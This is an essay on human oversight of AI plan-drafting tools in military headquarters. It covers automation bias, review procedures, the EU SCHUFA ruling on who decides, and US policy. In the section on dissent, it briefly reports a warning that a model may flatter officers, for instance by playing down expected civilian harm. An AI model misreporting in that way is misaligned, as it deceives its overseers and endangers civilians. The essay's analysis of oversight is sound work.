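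A staff could expose the assumption that the bridge will stay intact by asking, "What does this paragraph take for granted about the enemy?" Asking this takes minutes, whereas wargaming one turn takes half an hour. The poor result for the what-if question is no reason to give up wargaming, because in wargaming an intelligence officer who knows the enemy argues back.

### When explanations help

Software can also explain its advice, but this may not reduce blind acceptance. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine what it says.

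Explanations do help under one condition. Across five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation for a march time could pass this test:

18 km / 6 km per hour = 3 hours

If a draft states the speed it assumes for a road, an officer who knows that the road is flooded can see at once that the speed is wrong. An explanation such as "The enemy will keep the bridge intact because it needs it for a counterattack" is just as easy to read, but checking it means redoing much of the intelligence officer's work. A staff could ask for easily checked explanations throughout the draft and treat explanations that are hard to check as claims that need their own evidence.

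Withholding part of an explanation to make people think has had mixed results. In one study that *AI Watchdog* describes, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. In another study, splitting a data analysis into steps and assumptions that people could edit made it easier for them to check and steer the result.

A draft could also list its sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users showed less overreliance when answers listed sources, and were more confident in their own answers. But a list of sources doesn't explain how they support the answer. A draft order could link each task to the line in the division's order that requires it, which would have exposed the control measures that the Fort Polk brigade's tools made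 up.

Explanations can also reduce distrust of AI, as they did in the Israeli targeting experiment whose abstract Schneier reprints.

### Critics, training and planted errors

An assigned critic is an officer whose job is to find faults in the draft. None of the experiments above included one, so the case for critics rests on indirect evidence. The NASA crews with automated checklists talked less before deciding, and assigning a critic would restore some of that discussion by requiring it. But a critic who starts from the draft may adopt its assumptions. It would probably be better to give the critic the division's order and the map first, and the draft only after they have written down what they expect to find in it.

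A fair test would also have to separate the critic's effect from the effect of extra review time. If a captain spends twenty minutes criticizing a plan, the reviewer in the comparison group should get an extra twenty minutes. Critics could also lead commanders to reject plans needlessly, since an officer ordered to find fault will usually find some.

The evidence on training is weak for a different reason. Researchers have tested trained people, such as the physicians in Pakistan, without a comparable untrained group. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. These findings favour adding a question to the review procedure over adding another lecture, though officers may still need a course on the errors a tool tends to make.

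Training can also lead people to overestimate an AI's accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants practice cases in which the AI was right 85 percent of the time, to encourage reliance on it. In the test that followed, it was right only 58.3 percent of the time. An officer who learns to use a drafting tool on tidy classroom problems could similarly overestimate its accuracy in an exercise.

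Planted errors have so far been used mainly to measure deference, but they might also reduce it by making errors more common. Suppose a staff reviews 50 drafts in a week and one has a serious fault. If a trusted officer adds five drafts with planted faults, 6 of 55 are faulty, and the share rises from 2 to 11 percent. In Rovira's experiment, wrong advice did less damage when the advice was less reliable overall, which gives some reason to expect that reviewers would check more closely. However, none of these experiments compared reviewers who expected planted errors with reviewers who did not.

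Too many planted errors would make participants distrust the AI, which is why Rastogi and colleagues limited theirs to 8 of 36. The errors also have to resemble real ones. A staff that practises on misspelled unit names will not get better at noticing a plan that relies on an infrared weapon under cloud. Somebody must also remove every planted error before the order goes out, so it makes sense to begin in exercises.

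### When a stricter review is worth it

Most of these methods make reviewers harder to persuade, so reviewers will also reject some good drafts. Suppose a method halves the share of bad drafts that reviewers approve but also makes them reject 10 percent of the good drafts they would otherwise have approved. That method helps only if enough of the drafts are bad.

Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad and *a* the share of bad drafts that reviewers approve under the ordinary procedure. Per draft reviewed, the method has two effects:

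bad approvals avoided = b × (a / 2)

good drafts lost = (1 − b) × 0.10

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the method helps when the first quantity is larger:

b × (a / 2) > (1 − b) × 0.10

b × (a / 2 + 0.10) > 0.10

b > 0.10 / (0.10 + a / 2)

If reviewers normally approve 60 percent of bad drafts, the stricter review does more good than harm only when the share of bad drafts exceeds 0.10 / 0.40, or 25 percent. Take 1,000 drafts of which 250 are bad. The ordinary review approves 150 of the bad ones and the stricter review approves 75. The stricter review also rejects 75 of the 750 good ones, so the gain and the loss are equal.

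Careful reviewers have less to gain. If they already catch 80 percent of bad drafts, *a* is 0.20 and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

The two mistakes are rarely equal in war. If approving a bad draft is *k* times as costly as rejecting a good one, the threshold becomes:

b > 0.10 / (0.10 + k × a / 2)

| How much worse it is to approve a bad draft (k) | Share of bad drafts above which the method helps (a = 60%) |
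|---|---|
| Equally bad | 25% |
| 3 times worse | 10% |
| 10 times worse | 3.2% |
| 30 times worse | 1.1% |

In the Air Force trials, such a review would be worthwhile for the tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, even if approving a bad plan were no more harmful than rejecting a good one. For the tool whose plans were 97 percent viable, approving a bad plan would have to be about 11 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. A headquarters can change that ratio by making rejection less disruptive. If a rejected draft only goes to a second officer for twenty minutes, a mistaken rejection does far less harm than if it sends the whole staff back to COA development.

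Buçinca and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in real data. A quarter of their questions came with wrong advice, so the table's figures imply how often people chose correctly when the advice was right:

advice shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The gains and losses would therefore cancel out if 5 / (5 + 19), or about 21 percent, of the advice were wrong. In the experiment, 25 percent was wrong, just above that threshold, which fits with the finding that overall accuracy barely changed. The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be chance, but if it is real, the same design would have lowered overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong less than about 21 percent of the time.

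### A review sequence to test

A headquarters could combine the more promising methods in the following order. The last column gives the drawback or risk that a trial should measure alongside any benefit.

| Step | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The commander reads the situation and writes a short outline plan before seeing any draft. | Some: forcing as a group reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but three forcing methods failed in psychiatric risk decisions. | The commander may cling to a wrong outline. |
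| 2. The software shows facts about each course of action without scores or ranking. | Good for simple targeting choices in two simulations. | Slower decisions, and less help when the software is right. |
| 3. Reviewers name the assumption behind each main task. | Weak: better than a what-if question, not clearly better than none. | A few minutes per task, and perhaps a false sense of having checked. |
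| 4. Reviewers spend more time where the software reports low confidence, and know why. | Some: it helped on those cases but not overall. | Confident errors get less attention. |
| 5. A critic who has worked from the original order attacks the draft. | None from these experiments. | An officer's time, and needless rejections. |
| 6. In exercises, an officer plants realistic faults and tells reviewers afterwards what they missed. | Established for measuring deference, untested as a remedy. | Distrust of a sound tool, and faults that nobody removes. |

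Hay's article for the Modern War Institute proposes running such experiments at the Army's combat training centres. It suggests varying fatigue and how AI output appears, for example as confidence scores, ranked lists or coloured indicators. A rested staff might follow all six steps, while an exhausted one might tick them off without thinking.

The six steps should be tested separately as well as together. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear gain from combining two questions, and testing only the full set wouldn't show which steps staffs could skip when time is short. Organisers could start by randomly assigning staffs to do step 1, step 3, both or neither, with the same total time for everyone.

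These experiments would need more reviews of good drafts than of bad ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the approval of bad drafts from 60 to 30 percent, a trial needs about 42 reviews of bad drafts in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in the rejection of good drafts from 5 to 15 percent, it needs about 140 reviews of good drafts in each group. Both numbers would be higher if each officer reviewed several drafts. A trial with only bad drafts would need fewer reviews, but it would favour any procedure that makes officers reject more drafts.

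## When the person who approves is the decider

In December 2023, the European Union's highest court ruled on who makes a decision when one organisation calculates a recommendation and another acts on it. The case was about credit scores and the ruling doesn't bind any army, but much of the reasoning also applies to draft orders.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to its business partners. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied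 information and that its partners made the actual decisions. Defenders of military drafting tools similarly say that commanders make the actual decisions.

The case reached a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include explicit consent.

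The CJEU considered the article's three conditions in turn in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, a significant effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

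The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the detailed explanation that the law requires for automated decisions. The lender could not give one either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. A headquarters could have the same gap if the software company says that the commander decided and the commander cannot say why the software discarded the other plans.

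The Court left open whether the lender's refusal was also an automated decision, and it did not hold that the lender had made no decision. By analogy, the person who approves a draft can still be one of the deciders, even when the draft determines much of the outcome.

The Court's principle was stronger than its evidence that lenders relied on the score. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often a refusal follows a bad score, but a bank that looked only at an applicant's unpaid debts might have refused the same people. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took the lenders' reliance on the score from the Wiesbaden court's description.

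The judgment does not apply to military planning because it interprets only the GDPR. That law excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. Article 22 also protects people whose personal data a computer has processed, while planning a river crossing mostly involves evaluating ground and units. Compiling a list of suspected militants does involve evaluating people, but the exclusions would still apply to an EU army's operations, and the CJEU has no jurisdiction over how US forces plan.

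### How later cases tested reliance

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed after the judgment about how to prove that a lender had drawn strongly on a score. A regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. One in Bayreuth presumed such influence unless SCHUFA could disprove it, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted concrete evidence about the individual refusal, partly because lending rules require banks to also consider things such as income.

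On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for claimants to prove that their SCHUFA score was decisive in a firm's decision. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that they now need to show only that the firm received their score and made an adverse decision around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, since outsiders can rarely find out how much weight a firm gave it. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had required too much proof. The judges sent four cases back for a new hearing, so SCHUFA doesn't yet have to disclose more.

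That presumption makes sense in a lawsuit where one side holds all the evidence, but it would be a poor way to study commanders, because every approved draft reaches the commander shortly before approval.

It is sometimes easy to tell that no person made the decision. An Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that the data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved.

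Cases are harder when a person does look at the result. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a Portuguese university that planned to use software to monitor students by webcam during exams and score how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that its professors would make the final decision. The data protection authority rejected this argument in 2021 because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores or criteria for departing from them, so they might approve the software's conclusions as a rule. That same year, the Spanish authority reached the opposite result for Caixabank, whose employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgement on credit and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million, partly for not telling customers enough about the profiles.

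Mike also adopts a demanding standard from the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, under which an organisation that claims a human decided must show that someone intervened in the particular case in a way that would have changed the outcome. This standard is hard to apply when a reviewer examines a draft carefully and agrees with it. Mike's view that the SCHUFA judgment confirmed the Portuguese reasoning goes too far, because the CJEU did not examine what bank employees did with the scores.

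### Two commanders who approve 95 percent

Suppose two brigade commanders, Colonel Marsh and Colonel Pike, each approve 95 percent of the drafts their software produces. Marsh would have written much the same plans herself, but Pike would have approved the opposite plan if the software had drafted it. Nobody could tell the two commanders apart from their signed orders or their approval rates.

There are at least four accounts of what makes someone the decider. The simplest is that the decider is whoever has formal authority to approve, so both colonels qualify. This account is useful because battalions need to know whose orders to obey. But Pike would qualify even if he signed without opening the file. The Pentagon promises that commanders using Agent Network will "remain in charge of every decision," but unless that promise also covers how they review the options, it guarantees only their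 formal authority.

On the endorsement account, a person who approves a plan is the decider if they could give reasons for approving it. Marsh can explain why she wants to cross the river upstream. Pike can too, but he takes his reasons from the draft. If it proposes the crossing, he says the crossing avoids the defenders' guns, and if it proposes the road attack, he says speed matters most. To exclude Pike, the account has to require that a person's reasons would also have led them to reject the opposite plan if the draft had proposed it.

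Sometimes, though, two plans are about equally good, and a sensible commander would sign either. Pike's willingness to sign either one is a problem only if the plans differ in something he says he cares about.

A third account is based on causal influence, meaning whether the commander's judgement changes the outcome. The draft already matches what Marsh wants, so the same order would have gone out if she had missed the review and her deputy had approved it without scrutiny. Read literally, Sarra's standard implies that no human decided. That can't be right, because Marsh could then become the decider by making a pointless change.

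The account works better if it considers what would have happened with other drafts. A thermostat that stays off during a mild week still controls the temperature, because it would switch on if the room got cold. If the software had proposed the road attack, Marsh would have changed the plan, whereas Pike would have signed it. Causal influence comes in degrees, though, and Pike has some through the 5 percent of plans he rejects. If he stops every plan that leaves the artillery without ammunition, for example, he rules out disasters and the software determines most of the rest.

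The last account requires that the approver be able to refuse in practice. Mike cites the legal scholar Biber, who argues that there is effectively no reviewer unless the person has a framework for interpreting the output, the authority to disagree with it and a practical opportunity to do so. For a commander, that opportunity depends on having time, information and an alternative plan.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, show how a commander short of time can lose this ability while keeping the formal power to accept, revise or reject advice. Sometimes time is inherently short, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes. Software might detect the launch sooner, but ruling out a false alarm could use up the minutes gained. In other cases superiors create the shortage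 by expecting people to keep pace with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues infer this expectation from the testimony about short target reviews in Gaza.

Like Hay, they note that an officer risks more blame for overriding the software than for following it. Officers may therefore feel less free to refuse than they formally are.

The two colonels are equally able to refuse, so that ability doesn't distinguish them. With four hours and a second plan ready, both could refuse, though Pike still signs whatever he gets. With 40 seconds, neither could, and the draft matches what Marsh wanted only by luck. But this account does help decide what to fix. Pike needs training or a different job if he has four hours, but may need only a better procedure if he has 40 seconds.

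| Account | Marsh | Pike | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Decides | Decides | Counts a signature on an unread file |
| Endorsement for reasons | Decides | Depends on whether his reasons rule out the opposite plan | The draft can supply the reasons |
| Causal influence across possible drafts | Decides | Decides little beyond avoiding disasters | Ordinary records don't show it |
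| Real ability to refuse | Depends on her time, information and alternatives | Depends on the same things | An ability may go unused |

The commander's causal influence on the order, across the different drafts the AI might have produced, comes closest to what people want to know when they ask whether a human decided. The other accounts still matter because an army needs formal authority to establish who answers for an order, and it can't fairly blame commanders for lacking influence if they had no real chance to refuse.

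### Telling the commanders apart

An exercise can measure how much the draft influences the commander by varying the draft at random. The organisers write two complete plans for each problem, one with an upstream crossing and one with a road attack, and ask independent judges to confirm that both would work. A coin toss then determines which plan the commander receives as the software's draft.

Suppose each colonel works through 40 such problems, and Marsh would have chosen the crossing in nearly all of them. The results might look like this:

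| Commander | Ordered the crossing when the draft proposed it | Ordered the crossing when the draft proposed the road attack | Difference | Drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 points | 21 of 40 |
| Pike | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 90 points | 38 of 40 |

The difference is the share of commanders who order the crossing with one draft minus the share who order it with the other. It is 0 if the draft has no effect on the decision and 100 points if the draft fully determines it. Unlike draft influence, it doesn't require a group that works without a draft.

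Under the coin toss, Pike's approval rate stays at 95 percent, while Marsh's falls to 53 percent. Marsh normally approves nearly everything because the software's output usually matches her own judgment, and the coin toss removes that match.

It would take far fewer than 40 problems to distinguish commanders as different as these. Suppose each receives three drafts that oppose the plan they would have written. If Pike approves such drafts 95 percent of the time and Marsh 10 percent, the chance of approving at least two of the three is:

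Pike: 0.95³ + (3 × 0.95² × 0.05) ≈ 99%

Marsh: 0.10³ + (3 × 0.10² × 0.90) ≈ 3%

A commander who approves half of the opposing drafts would be much harder to classify and would have to be tested on more problems. The organisers must also know what each commander would have written without a draft. Asking for an outline just before the draft arrives could change how the commander reads it, so it would be better to set a similar problem some weeks earlier with no draft.

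An average difference of 48 points across many commanders could mean that every commander gives the draft moderate weight, or that half are like Marsh and half like Pike. A headquarters would need a different remedy in each case, so the organisers should give each commander several drafts to find out which explanation is right.

### Commanders have always signed other people's plans

Pike has a good case that he made the decision. Long before language models existed, brigade commanders signed plans written by majors, and few people thought the majors were in command. A commander decides beforehand, by setting the intent, the criteria and the limits. Pike may have told his staff to take the bridge intact within three days and not to shell the town. If the crossing and the road attack both satisfy those instructions, he has settled what matters to him and delegated the rest. Similarly, someone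 who gives an architect a budget and asks for three bedrooms has decided quite a lot about the house, even if they would have accepted a different floor plan.

This is a serious objection, and it shows that random drafts alone can be unfair to Pike. A commander who chose every route would have less time for the decisions that only a commander can make. The Army's planning process also assumes that commanders delegate such choices.

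Organisers can test his defence by including drafts that break his own limits, such as 20 that involve shelling the town. If he stops 18, he is controlling the plan through his limits, but if he signs most of them, he is not the decider even by his own account. The organisers should also give the software two quite different statements of intent and compare the drafts. If the plans barely change, the intent had little effect on them.

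The defence is weaker if software also drafts the mission analysis on which the commander bases the intent. Even a careful intent may leave dozens of the decisions in an order uncovered. The criteria used to compare COAs are another weak point. Mike describes Hubková's argument that, in public administration, programmers' choices can embed legal judgements that officials using the tool cannot see. The weights in a COA comparison can hide military judgements in the same way, and Pike can't claim to have decided through criteria he never saw.

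Judging whether software has changed commanders' decisions would require knowing how often they change or reject the plans their human staff recommend. No armed force seems to have published such a figure. A 95 percent approval rate for software's plans would be nothing new if commanders already approve 95 percent of their staff's recommendations, but a large change if they approve 70 percent. That change could come from either better drafts or weaker review. A headquarters could start collecting the baseline immediately by recording the recommended and the approved plan at each decision briefing.

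The experiments on cadets and Israeli personnel don't fill this gap. They compared human and machine sources for single judgements about aircraft or strikes, and neither found that people deferred much more to the machine. This gives some support to Pike's claim that his relationship with the software is an old kind of relationship. But a staff differs from software in ways those experiments did not test.

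### Dissent and shared mistakes

A commander can question a staff officer, who can also object without being asked. For example, a major who thinks a river is too fast to cross may say so, or may look uneasy enough that the commander asks.

A commander can also question a language model, but will find it hard to tell whether the answer describes how the model produced the draft. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to buy systems that keep faithful, readable records of their reasoning. They also warn that a model may give officers the answers they want, for example by playing down expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Human staffs do this too, and a captain who wants a good evaluation may keep quiet about a flaw in the plan. The possibility of dissent is therefore an advantage of human staffs only where commanders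 welcome it. A headquarters could measure this by counting how often officers and the software point out a planted flaw without prompting.

The other reply concerns errors that many headquarters share. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that common AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that helps an army notice deception and surprise. Suppose four brigades each have a 10 percent chance of overlooking the enemy's plan to blow up the bridges. The chance that all four overlook it is:

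four independent staffs: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01%

four copies of one model that always err together: 10%

In both cases, an average of 0.4 brigades make the mistake. But a division can usually recover when one brigade fails, and may not when all four do. An enemy who discovers the blind spot can also exploit it in every brigade. If the division uses the same model to check the brigades' plans, the check is likely to miss the mistake too.

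Real staffs are far from independent. Their officers attended the same schools and use the same doctrine, including the same force ratios. Copies of a model can also differ if they receive different information or instructions, so the true figures would lie between the two extremes. Shared software also has an advantage, because fixing the error once fixes it for everyone, whereas retraining four staffs takes longer.

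Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are less convincing on how often people defer. They write that people in high-stakes operations accept 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. The physicians in Biro's study missed errors at about that rate, but the pilots and cadets followed bad advice less often, so no single range describes all these tasks.

They also argue that commanders develop judgement by using it, so relying on software could weaken the next generation's judgement. Marsh would have written the same plan today because she spent years writing plans. After five years of approving drafts, she might answer more like Pike. Nobody has shown this effect in commanders, but the possibility is a good reason to repeat the random-draft exercise every year or so.

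### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation. Because the requirement is about what the design allows, a system can meet it even if a particular commander never exercises that judgment.

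The directive doesn't cover most of the software that drafts plans. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not to decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected these systems because a human still gives the final approval, even though the software has already shaped the choice by then. A human staff also shapes the choice before the commander approves it, so the case for new rules has to rest on differences such as shared errors, speed and the difficulty of checking how the software reached its result.

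One proposal would extend the directive to name one person as accountable for each engagement that uses AI recommendations. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The extended directive would also require legal reviews of the software and logs of the system's reasoning.

Some of these proposals would help more than others. Naming an accountable person clarifies formal authority but doesn't give that person more influence. A duty to review carefully would do little for an officer with 40 seconds unless the rule also provided more time or limited the number of targets. The logs may be the most valuable, provided they also record what the officer saw, changed and rejected. All four proposals are mainly about targeting, so a logistics plan or an ordinary draft order could still fall outside them.

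### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that rules of this kind work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys such policies, 40 of them in an early version. Green found that they assume people can provide the oversight they call for, while the evidence suggests that people cannot. He also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

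Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes the requirement as fast becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy, from the White House to state legislatures.

A military example shows how Green's second point could work. Suppose a headquarters will accept a drafting tool only if no more than 2 percent of approved plans are seriously flawed. The tool's drafts are flawed 6 percent of the time, but the headquarters assumes that its officers will catch 90 percent of the flaws. In fact they catch a third, as Biro's physicians did on average. Leaving aside the plans that replace the rejected ones:

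expected flaws after review: 6% × 0.10 = 0.6%

actual flaws after review: 6% × 0.67 ≈ 4%

The officers' review reduces the number of flawed plans, but it also leads the headquarters to adopt a tool that fails its own standard.

One reply to Green is that "unable" is too sweeping. People can oversee some systems on some tasks, as the cadets did, especially if they know the subject and have time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. This suggests that some of the inability comes from working conditions an organisation could change.

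Another reply is that a headquarters that rejected a tool with a 6 percent error rate might end up with more bad plans. In the Air Force's trial, human planners did far worse than the best tool, though on unfamiliar problems. Green's criticism still holds if the headquarters compares the tool with its own staff honestly. An honest comparison must use the rate at which its officers actually catch errors, which the headquarters can know only by testing them.

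That is close to what Green recommends. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. For a drafting tool, the evidence could come from exercises with randomly varied and deliberately flawed drafts. Public review is harder, because publishing which errors officers miss would also reveal them to an enemy. Congressional committees could see the classified results, though they would have fewer outside experts to help them judge whether the exercises had been a fair test.
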